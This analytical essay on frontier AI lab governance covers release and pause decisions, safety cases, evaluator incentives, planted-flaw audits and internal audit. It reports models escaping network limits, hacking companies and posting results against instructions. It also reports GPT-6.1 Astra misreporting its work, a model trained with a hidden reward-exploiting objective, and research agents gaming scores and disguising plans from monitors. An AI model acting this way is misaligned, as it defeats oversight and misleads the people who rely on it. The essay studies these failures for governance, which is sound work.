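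The committee's power became harder to take away in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to conditions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California as it turned its business into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI can rewrite its own framework, but it can't drop these conditions by itself. Under them, the committee stays with the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. It can require safeguards, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair cannot be a director of the company, though he can observe the company's board meetings. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

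Even so, to use its power over Heron, the committee would have to learn in time that the evaluators had wanted to wait.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together made the "ultimate determination" on whether to proceed. The wording left unclear whether both had to agree, which would have given the officer a veto. They then sent the decision and the reports behind it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust could not veto a launch. Its power comes from choosing directors, so it has a lot of influence over several years but very little in the week before a release.

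Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework required its AGI Safety Council or a similar body to approve the plan for a dangerous model, according to a passage quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*. The framework's third version no longer names the councils. They may still approve these plans, but outsiders can no longer tell whose approval is required.

### How the frameworks score on board oversight

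Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' safety frameworks on criteria that included board oversight. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others checked the scores for consistency between companies.

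OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90% for having a board committee that oversees risk. Anthropic scored 25% because its board received reports but had no designated risk committee. The other nine companies scored 10% or less. Committees of managers were even rarer. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for having one, but the median score was zero. SaferAI, whose staff wrote the study, had helped G42 write its framework. Anthropic scored 75% for oversight from outside the board because of its Trust, while ten companies scored zero.

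The scores are based only on documents, so they may not reflect a broken promise. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, but it released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. The scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 25% probably understates its current arrangements, because its board now has a safety and risk committee. OpenAI's 90% reflects a committee's right to see information and the board's right to reverse decisions, but it doesn't measure how often the directors have disagreed with executives or whether they knew enough to do so.

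The study is most useful for showing what labs could promise. A company that adopted the best governance commitments from across the twelve frameworks would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Banks and other industries already use board committees and risk officers, so labs could adopt them without inventing anything.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. A new version in February 2026 removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old policy required the board to approve revisions, so the directors presumably agreed to this one.

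The change was smaller than it looks, because the old promise already allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a competitor reached the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. Stelling and colleagues also credit Anthropic with explaining its reasons at length, which they contrast with unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

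The argument for dropping the pledge is that a careful lab that stops alone loses its influence while less careful ones carry on. Whether that is right depends on how rivals respond. If they would race ahead regardless, a pause adds little safety. If some of them would also like to slow down but don't want to go first, a lab that stops could make it easier for them. Making a pause depend on a big lead is also a problem, because the leading labs are usually close together. The condition would rarely be met, and it would go unmet when competitive pressure is strongest.

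### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved release

OpenAI's August pause followed an accident and a test result. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and on August 7 the company concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattack. On August 18 it disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It also put its largest planned run on hold and restarted it on August 28.

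EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Altman announced the pause and presented it as consistent with OpenAI's commitment to step in when its models' abilities outpace its safety work. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it wanted "the time necessary" to meet its own standards. It is not public who first recommended the pause or whether the board's committee was involved.

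Help Net Security reported that the decision significantly delayed frontier research, and many Astra workloads stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI acted when it only suspected that Astra was Critical, though it could have waited for confirmation. But the accident had already happened, and a test result alone might not have led OpenAI to make the same decision.

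OpenAI paused training for 11 days in September because a model in training had got past the company's network restrictions. It was the second training pause in three months (Gioino, *'We can't trust them completely'*, 2026). OpenAI's announcements again attribute the decision to the company as a whole, so outsiders can't tell whether safety staff ordered the pause or persuaded someone else to do so.

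OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Jain, the head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. He also said it was worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model was not one of those it had paused the week before.

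Here the evaluators' findings seem to have changed a major decision, though it isn't public who made it. The researchers may have had what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, without a formal veto. But their interests overlapped heavily with the company's. Altman told CNBC that the decision was part of the "normal course" of business because the model wouldn't have been good for users. A model that misleads customers and exceeds its instructions is both dangerous and a bad product. OpenAI also lost less than a full cancellation suggests, since it hoped to train later models from the same base.

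A harder test would be a model that customers wanted but evaluators considered dangerous, such as one that follows every instruction perfectly and is also very good at designing pathogens. None of OpenAI's three decisions clearly involved that conflict. Astra came closest, and OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards and restricted access to its cyber abilities.

### Internal use needs its own decision

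Even a strict rule about public releases can apply too late to prevent harm from a model's use inside the lab. Suppose evaluators can veto a model's public release in June, but employees have been using it to write code and run experiments since March. A veto would protect the public from the model as a product, but not from the effects of anything it had already done inside the lab.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model from internal use over safety concerns. The model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, got onto the internet and posted them publicly, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Because the model was in use only inside the company, a release committee would have had no reason to meet about it.

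Models inside a lab often have fewer safeguards than the public versions. OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic's models were running without the usual monitoring when they hacked three companies, as Gioino reported. There is a legitimate reason for this, because an evaluator can't measure what Heron can do if a filter keeps stopping it. But a test of dangerous abilities can therefore be riskier than a release, so somebody should have to approve the test itself.

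In April 2025, Stix and colleagues wrote that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". They recommended that labs extend their safety frameworks to internal deployment and limit who can use the most capable systems. California's SB-53 now requires large developers' frameworks to address internal use.

OpenAI's rules have moved in this direction, though unevenly. The Preparedness Framework required safeguards only before release, unless a model reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers released models, but it covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. It also defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. An agent that breaks into another company would usually do far less damage, though the break-in might be a warning of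 something worse.

By November OpenAI required one safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before it could be released. Separate reviews are an improvement because the two steps carry different risks. The main risk of a public release is what millions of strangers might ask Heron to do, while the risk of internal use is what Heron might do with access to the company's code and systems, including the systems used to monitor it.

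The approval should also state what Heron may do. "Internal use" could mean that 20 researchers ask it questions, or that thousands of copies edit the training code overnight. If a lab approves the first use and gradually moves to the second, nobody has decided to allow the second. A simple rule would require fresh approval before a model gets new permissions.

### Safety cases before training continues

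OpenAI's September proposal for safety cases would also require a decision during training, even earlier than internal use, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continued. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested using them for decisions about developing a model as well as deploying it.

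Requiring a safety case mainly changes what happens when nobody knows enough. Under an ordinary release rule, Heron goes ahead unless evaluators find a danger. If Heron needs a safety case, it stops unless its developers can show that it is safe enough. Suppose testing gives a clear answer for only 60 of 100 models. On the same evidence, the other 40 would go ahead under the first rule and wait under the second. The second rule brings the lab closer to Aghion and Tirole's economic model, in which nothing happens when nobody is informed.

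*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI's safety case process would work. The safety case has to cover the model's training, the sandbox that contains it and the monitoring. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each of them can veto the run. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the documents. Training pauses automatically if staff don't respond to a priority alert in time.

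Giving each reviewer a veto catches more dangerous runs but also blocks more safe ones. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw and a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe run. If their judgements are independent and any one of them can stop a run, they will stop 87.5% of flawed runs and 27% of safe ones. If all three had to agree, they would stop only 12.5% of flawed runs. In practice the reviewers read the same document and would tend to miss the same flaws, so individual vetoes would catch somewhere between 50% and 87.5% of flawed runs. The dissent report could help by giving reviewers a document that the training team didn't write.

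Another reason the vetoes are less independent than they look is that two of the three named reviewers lead research. Since the July merger, the head of safety may also report to someone in research, who can influence her career and might question her decision to stop an important run. She can use her veto without persuading anyone first, which is a big advantage over giving advice, but doing so could hurt her career. Protection from dismissal would strengthen the veto. OpenAI also wants to hold the leaders of a training run directly responsible for its safety case and reflect this in their performance reviews, which would give the people who most want to continue a reason to take the case seriously.

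Writing a convincing safety case may be much harder for a model than for an aircraft, because each new level of ability can bring unexpected behaviour. OpenAI concedes this and calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". A lab under pressure could therefore accept a weak argument in the right format. Checking whether reviewers ever reject a case can help detect this. If they approved every run for two years, a board member would want to find out whether the training teams were extremely careful or the reviews had become a formality.

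### Executive discretion and rules that labs can rewrite

The best argument for leaving these decisions to executives is that nobody can write good rules for models that don't exist yet. OpenAI's capability thresholds mostly concern what a model can do, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved, so a lab that followed only its thresholds might have released it. Executives can also respond to evidence that falls short of a formal trigger, as OpenAI did with Astra in early August.

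Someone also has to weigh the downsides of stopping. An evaluator with an absolute veto and no responsibility for the company could block a useful medical model over a remote risk, and would face few consequences if she was wrong. Caputo, who favours more independence for safety staff, accepts that it can reduce what lawyers call "energy in the executive". If five people can each stop a project, it may be hard to hold any of them responsible for the outcome.

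Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because of cybersecurity risks, which many people saw as responsible. But Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a system that depends on which chief executive is in charge "is not a safety regime". One executive's good decisions don't protect anyone from a successor, or from the same executive in a year when the company is short of money.

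Written rules have a similar weakness if the lab can change them, because they hold only when following them costs less than changing them. Suppose that rewriting a safety rule would cost a lab $100 million in lost trust and departing staff. The lab will obey the rule if it delays a launch by a week at a cost of $40 million, but has a reason to rewrite it if the delay is two months and costs $350 million. California law adds little to the cost of rewriting, because the fine is at most $1 million per violation, and a lab that changes its framework first may not violate the law at all.

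Labs change these rules often. According to eWeek, OpenAI was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework in August while its largest run was on hold. It had good reason to update the framework, since the Hugging Face attack had exposed gaps, but outsiders would have trouble telling whether OpenAI had improved a rule because of what it had learned or relaxed it because the delay was expensive. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's February 2025 draft committed it to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some situations, and that by August this had become "may notify".

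Published rules are better than private discretion because people can see when they change. OpenAI promises to publish major changes to its governance framework, with reasons, within 30 days. This creates a useful record, but publication could come after a launch that the change made possible. The company also presents those changes to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring the committee's approval.

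A lab could make its rules more binding and still be able to improve them. It could let safety staff tighten a rule at once, but require the board committee's consent to loosen one and apply the looser version only to models whose training hasn't started. Heron would then have to meet the standard in force when the lab decided to build it. If that standard turned out to be badly wrong, the committee could grant an exception and publish its reasons before the launch.

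No single lab can solve the problem of competitors continuing when it stops. On December 1, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) described an OpenAI plan that would require all developers to show that their safeguards work before exceeding agreed levels of ability. A lab that stopped at one of those levels would know that its rivals had to stop there too. The plan doesn't specify the levels or what would count as passing the checks. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a shared standards body for early 2027, according to Zvi. If that body gets the power to approve changes to labs' rules, a lab could no longer loosen its own rules during a difficult launch without approval.

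## How internal evaluations are run and checked

A rule that blocks Heron's release once it can solve 8 of 20 hacking exercises works only if evaluators measure that ability properly. They make many choices to produce a score, and few of these appear in the summary executives read. Any of the choices can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, often unintentionally.

### From a threat to a written report

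The evaluators first need a specific threat to test for. "Cyberattack" is too broad, so they might picture a small criminal gang using Heron to break into hospital networks. Heron would look less dangerous if they pictured a government's best hackers, who can already do everything it can, and more dangerous if they pictured a gang with unlimited time and no fear of arrest. An evaluator in a hurry will probably reuse last year's threat because she already has tests for it, so she may miss anything that only this year's model can do.

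Next they choose tasks to represent the threat. If an evaluator replaces four exercises that Heron can solve with four harder ones that it can't, Heron's score falls from 9 to 5. She could defend the change, since a test that every new model passes is not very informative. Mistakes also affect the score. An exercise with a misconfigured server lowers it because the exercise is impossible to solve. If an exercise's solution appeared in the training data, the score rises because Heron may reproduce the answer without working it out.

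The evaluators also need the right version of the model. Heron's safety training teaches it to refuse requests for attack code, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than inability. Evaluators can avoid this problem by testing a version without that training, but somebody has to build it, and an evaluator with three days may have to use whatever is ready. She could also exaggerate the risk by presenting the unrestricted version's score as if it applied to the public version, which will have refusals and filters.

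Elicitation leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose Heron has a 10% chance of solving each exercise on any one attempt. It would solve about 2 of the 20 with one attempt at each, and about 13 with ten. The relevant number depends on the attacker. The ten-attempt test is closer to the situation of a gang that can keep retrying without consequence, but a gang whose first failure sets off an alarm gets only one attempt.

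Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, scored 95% on a set of high-school-level hacking problems by using better prompts, tools and repeated attempts. An earlier Google DeepMind study had reported 29% on the same set. These methods, known as elicitation, explain only part of the gap because the two teams used different models. Further elicitation can only add to the abilities a model has already shown, so evaluators who run out of time for it nearly always make the model look safer than it is.

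They then score the results, which depend partly on chance. If Heron solves each exercise with a probability of 40%, its expected score is 8, but it will score below 8 about 42% of the time. A team that wants to launch could run the whole set three times and report the lowest score, which would be under the threshold 80% of the time. If an alarmed evaluator reported the highest of the three instead, that score would reach the threshold 93% of the time. Evaluators should also decide what counts as a success before they see any transcripts. For example, if Heron breaks into the hospital's network but can't find the patient records, they could reasonably call that a pass or a fail.

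A score of 7 might mean that Heron is safely below the threshold, or that it was one exercise short of it after two days of elicitation. Tests of how a model behaves are even harder to interpret, because the model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that David Robinson, the former employee who described the failed kill switch, raised this concern. Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York City Council that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations" (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, so he was not describing something he had seen there.

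The final step is a written report, which should state how long the evaluators worked, how many attempts they allowed and what they left untested. Without these details, a brief search and a thorough one can be summarized in the same reassuring sentence. An evaluator who wants to stop the launch can also mislead with true statements, for instance by opening with the most frightening of 500 transcripts.

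### Shortened tests and late reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that the company had cut the time for testing some models from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI released that April. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation saves time on existing tests, but it helps less with the slow work of finding abilities that nobody thought to test for.

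Some safety reports also came out after launch. OpenAI released its deep research tool on February 2, 2025, and published the safety report 23 days later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, calling the release experimental, and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. A late report doesn't prove the lab tested late, because executives may have had the results in time. But a lab that has to publish before launch must give its evaluators time to finish writing, and readers can object before the release decision is final.

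Robinson oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 frontier launches and helped draft its Preparedness Framework, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. On October 3, 2026, days after resigning, he published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in The Atlantic. He wrote that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next and "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed".

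In a radio interview that month, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach had worked well for chatbots, but he thought agents that act in the world needed far more redundancy. He gave the example of an airport mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. The plane does not crash, because other safeguards catch the mistake. In the essay he asked AI companies to draw more on safety expertise from other fields. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he also said that before anyone builds much more capable systems, new science is needed to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

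OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. It also pointed to its growing work with outside evaluators and to better monitoring during training, according to Mint. The pauses in August and September and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra support OpenAI's reply. But Robinson told the journalist Ezra Klein that OpenAI kept training and deploying dangerous models while publishing warnings about them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026).

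These accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's reply describes what it does once it knows a model is dangerous, but a company can respond well to alarming results and still give its evaluators too little time to find them. Robinson's job was to document other people's tests, so he could see how rushed the reports were but was less able to judge whether a particular score was wrong. His main complaint is about culture, which outsiders can't easily check. OpenAI could settle part of the dispute by publishing how many days its evaluators had with each model and how much testing they did on the final version.

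### When an evaluator sides with the launch team

Time pressure affects honest evaluators, but some evaluators may also have a reason to hide what they find. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models an owner who hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence that the worker wants kept from the owner. She can conceal this evidence but cannot forge it, and the worker can offer her something in return for concealing it.

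In a simplified version for AI labs, the launch team gains S if an evaluator stays silent about a problem. The team can pass on only a share k of this gain because it can't pay her directly. It can offer goodwill, early access to checkpoints, support for a promotion or a job on the next model. The evaluator reports the problem if her reward or protection for reporting is greater than kS. If S is 10 and k is 0.2, the reward or protection must be worth more than 2.

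| Situation | S | k | Reward must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
| The launch team's bonus doubles | 20 | 0.2 | 4 |
| The evaluator hopes to join the launch team next year | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Somebody outside research decides her promotion | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |

Without anyone proposing a deal, an evaluator may start to phrase her findings more gently after noticing that her friendlier colleagues get their checkpoints on Monday while she gets hers on Thursday. Letting evaluators sit beside researchers therefore has a drawback, since people who work together have more favours to trade. This is another reason to have someone outside research decide evaluators' pay.

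Checking her work lowers the reward the lab needs to offer. Suppose there is a 25% chance that somebody later discovers what she hid, and that she would lose 4 if they did. Her expected loss from hiding the problem is now 1, so in the starting case any reward above 1 is enough to make her report it.

Rewarding evaluators simply for bad news would be a mistake. The supervisor in Tirole's model cannot invent evidence, but a real evaluator can make results look worse by choosing frightening threats, allowing endless attempts and reporting the highest of three scores. A lab does better to protect anyone who reports a problem and to reward accurate work whatever the result. The model also assumes that the person at the top wants the truth. If the chief executive would rather not know, he or she becomes a second party who prefers the evaluator's silence, and only the board is left to reward the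 evaluator for speaking up.

### Plans, opponents and repeat tests

A registered list of tests makes a missing result harder to hide, but a team can still run a listed test badly or choose among several runs. The plan should also specify the model version, the number of attempts, the time allowed for elicitation and the rule for scoring partial successes. If it requires the team to report the average of three runs, nobody can pick the lowest score without breaking the plan.

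A lab can also have two teams argue opposite cases. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why a single investigator may examine both sides poorly. Suppose investigating the case for releasing Heron takes 1 unit of effort and has a 40% chance of producing strong evidence, and the same is true of the case for stopping it. The lab's default is a limited release. The lab can't see how hard anyone looked, so it can base rewards only on its final decision.

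An evaluator who finds strong evidence on both sides leaves the lab with its default decision, just as if she had found nothing. She therefore gains little from investigating the second side. The lab would have to promise her 12.5 units for moving it away from the default in either direction, and would pay 6 on average. If one team argues for release and another argues for stopping, the lab has to promise each only about 4.2 units for winning. It then pays 2 in total on average, which just covers the teams' effort.

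A lab already has a launch team arguing for release, so it mainly needs to fund a team to argue against it. The dissent report in OpenAI's safety case proposal serves a similar purpose for training runs. Each team will hide whatever hurts its case, so both should get the same complete logs, which let each find what the other leaves out. The opposing team can also exaggerate, and an executive who expects this may discount even its good arguments.

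Repeating evaluations is simpler. If a second team repeats a random quarter of them, the first team can't predict which ones will be checked. The second team should write its own prompts and tools, because reusing the first team's will repeat the original mistakes. Suppose the first team gets Heron to solve 9 exercises and the second gets it to solve 12. The first team may have done nothing wrong, but its score understated what Heron can do, and the second team's score may too.

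Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many flaws both teams missed. Suppose one team finds 10 flaws in Heron's safeguards and another finds 8, with 4 in common. The second team found 40% of the flaws the first team found, so its 8 flaws may be about 40% of the total, which would be 20. Together the teams have found 14, which would leave about 6. The real number is probably higher, since a flaw that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other.

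### Blind trials with planted flaws

A lab can plant a known flaw and see whether its evaluators find it. This can reveal a weakness that all the evaluators share, which repeat tests can't. In 2015 undercover US investigators ran a similar test at airports and got fake weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to leaked results. The screeners' ordinary records would not have shown this, because nobody records the weapons that screeners miss.

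In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran a trial of this kind on a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. The objective was to get high scores from the reward models that grade answers during training, even by exploiting their errors. For example, the model learned from invented documents that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and it added chocolate where it didn't belong.

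Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They examined the model's internal workings, tested it with unusual prompts and searched the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

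This suggests that evaluators need deep access, though one failed team is weak evidence. The teams also knew they were in an exercise and could expect to find something, while an evaluator in the week before a launch may expect to find nothing. The researchers had taught the model its objective through documents that remained in the training data, and an objective that a model developed by accident might leave no such evidence there.

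A lab that ran these trials regularly would learn how much to trust its evaluators. Suppose it gives them 20 models, plants a flaw in 10, and they flag 7 of the flawed models and 2 of the clean ones. If the chief executive thought there was a 20% chance that Heron had a similar flaw, a clean report should lower this to about 9%, and a warning should raise it to about 47%. The clean models matter as much as the flawed ones, because evaluators who flag everything would find every planted flaw and tell her nothing. These percentages apply only to flaws like the planted ones, so the lab should keep planting new kinds.

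Anthropic has also tried having colleagues review a finished risk report. In 2025 its alignment researchers wrote a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work or contribute to a catastrophe in other ways, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to look for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments, wrote a separate review in which it broadly agreed with the conclusion but criticised parts of the reasoning. Anthropic published the review, which lets outsiders see where its staff disagree. However, the reviewers worked for the company whose models they were judging, and reviewers of a written argument can miss a badly run test unless they also look at the raw results.

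### Mistaking capability for safety progress

Executives also use tests to judge whether safety research is working, but a newer model may do better on a safety test only because it is more capable. For instance, it might give fewer false answers because it knows more facts, even if nobody has made it more honest.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety tests with their general ability. Scores on many of the tests rose closely with ability, but scores on some did not, so this correlation is a problem with particular tests and not with safety measurement as a whole.

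Suppose Heron scores 72 on a truthfulness test and its predecessor scored 60. The safety team reports a gain of 12 points. Across the lab's earlier models, each extra point of general ability came with 1.1 extra points on this test, and Heron scores 10 points higher than its predecessor on general ability. The lab should therefore have expected 11 of the 12 points without any new safety research, and the last point could easily be noise.

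The 11 points are still good for users. But if the chief executive credits them to safety research, she may think her safety team is keeping up with the dangers of more capable models when it isn't. Kokotajlo warned the New York council that AI companies risk thinking they have solved a problem when they have "just applied some duct tape that will fall off later".

In a fairer comparison, the lab trains one copy of Heron with the new safety method and one without it, checks that their general ability is about the same, and runs both on a test that the method's inventors never saw. This takes extra compute, which safety teams may struggle to get, but it measures what the research contributed.

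### When AI systems do the evaluating

Anthropic researchers used a similar design in August 2026 to measure work by AI systems (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). They asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that would fix ten known problems in other models, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed methods, trained a small model with them, saw the scores and tried again.

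The best methods reduced all ten problems, both on the tests the agents used and on one they never saw. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents could optimise against only one test, the gains did not carry over to others, which is a reason for labs not to judge safety research by a single score.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven problems the humans tackled. But the humans couldn't see results and improve their ideas. The agents' winning method was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good the winner is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

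In its summary of the deception results, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%, averaged across six people's proposals. It also reports that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. An executive given a write-up with only the first comparison would get a very different idea of how far ahead the agents were.

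Chen and colleagues used several checks that a lab could also use on human evaluators. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any results, and could not change the description afterwards. Another AI system read the code to see whether it matched the description. A separate evaluator scored the results, and the operating system blocked the agents from accessing the hidden test.

Some agents still cheated. The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents copied the test's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. The method that the researchers reported was not among those flagged. The true rate of cheating may be higher, because 2.4% includes only what the monitors caught. If they caught half, the rate was 4.9%. Anthropic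 is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of the cheating, since Claude's reasoning still tends to reveal its intentions, but adds that this may not be true of future models.

Automation greatly reduces the cost of checks that labs skip for lack of time. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150. A lab could afford to repeat every test ten times or run a planted-flaw trial every week.

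But Chen and colleagues tested only problems that already had good measurements, and much of an evaluator's work is finding problems that lack them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, argues that automated research on tasks that are hard to supervise could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither humans nor AI systems notice. The lab could then be confident that an unsafe model was safe, even if the AI systems doing the research were not trying to deceive anyone.

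Using more AI evaluators may not help, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If five independent evaluators each miss 10% of dangers, all five together will miss only 1 in 100,000. If they are copies that miss exactly the same dangers, together they will still miss 10%. In Chen and colleagues' study, the automated researchers and the monitor that approved their code were all instances of Claude Opus 4.8.

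One of Anthropic's automated checks has already missed an incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests for similar behaviour, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the search found the three breaches that the company disclosed in July but missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed these in August while collecting material for METR and found a fourth incident in them, dating from January. Having a second process catch what the first missed is roughly the redundancy that Robinson wanted.

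An AI evaluator doesn't hope for promotion or a job on the launch team, so Tirole's model applies to it differently. The launch team could influence it by choosing which model does the evaluating, writing its instructions or training it, and none of this would look like a favour. Internal evaluators should therefore control the AI evaluator's version and instructions, and record every change. They should also test it with planted flaws before relying on it, preferably alongside a model from another developer, which is less likely to share its blind spots.

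## Internal audit and outside evaluators

Repeat tests and planted flaws help only if the lab uses them, and the people who would notice a skipped test mostly work for the executives who want to launch. A board can get a second opinion from outside evaluators or from internal audit, whose staff work at the lab but answer to the directors.

### What an internal auditor would do

Schuett argues that every frontier developer should have an internal audit team that reports to the board, usually through its audit committee, and takes no part in building or selling models. In companies that have both a chief risk officer and a head of audit, the head of audit tells the board how far it can trust the chief risk officer's reports on the size of the risks.

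An auditor would therefore ask how the evaluators chose their hacking exercises and whether anyone with a stake in the launch interpreted the scores. She would spend little time finding out what Heron can do. Schuett suggests that auditors try to predict later test results from earlier ones, which would show executives how far they can rely on the tests. He also suggests that auditors find out which tests other labs run, and that they hire outside hackers to attack the lab's security.

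To check whether a lab follows its safety framework, Schuett would have auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents. He doesn't specify the day-to-day procedure, but an auditor at Heron's lab might start by listing what the framework requires, such as finishing the hacking tests before approving a release. She would then ask for the records that each step should have produced. If the evaluators finished their report two days after the chief executive approved Heron, he cannot have relied on it. She would also interview the evaluators without their managers present, because a lab that treats the framework as a formality can still have complete records. Executives would see a draft so they could correct mistakes, but the board would receive her findings even if the executives disagreed with them. Six months later, she would check whether anything had changed.

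An auditor can't examine every decision. If a lab made 200 decisions under its framework in a year and broke its own rules in 20 of them, a random sample of 20 decisions would have about an 89% chance of including at least one violation. If the lab broke its rules only twice, the chance would fall to 19%, and those two violations could be the most important. Sampling is fine for routine decisions, but the auditor should read every decision to release a model or run a dangerous test.

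Few labs have promised anything like this. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in December 2025 got zero for internal audit, although the companies may still have internal auditors. Many large companies do, and the New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have them. But internal auditors usually work on financial controls, and someone who spends the year checking revenue and payroll will not notice that an evaluator had three days for testing that needed three weeks.

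### Friction, capture and expertise

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit would slow a lab down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods. Fixing them and repeating the tests could have taken weeks or months more. He adds that a delay can be in the company's interest, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration.

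That argument is less persuasive now that labs release models more often. But most audit work doesn't have to delay a launch. The auditor can study how the lab handled Heron after its release, in time to improve the process for its successor. Before the launch, she only needs to confirm that the lab ran the required tests and that the decision-makers saw the results. If the lab registered its tests in advance, this might take a day.

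Executives can also capture the auditors through informal influence, even where the auditors formally answer to the board. A chief executive who controls the audit budget, or who can offer the head of audit a better job, can influence her much as a launch team can influence a friendly evaluator. The board can reduce this influence by keeping for itself the power to hire, pay and dismiss the head of audit. Schuett also wants outside auditors to complement the internal ones.

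The hardest weakness to fix is that an audit depends on the auditor's competence. Hardly anyone has experience of both AI and internal audit, so Schuett suggests that labs train professional auditors in AI and AI governance specialists in auditing. An auditor who can't tell careful elicitation from a rushed attempt will only confirm that the evaluators filled in the section on elicitation. The board could test its auditors as labs can test evaluators, by inserting a false date or removing a result from the records and seeing who notices.

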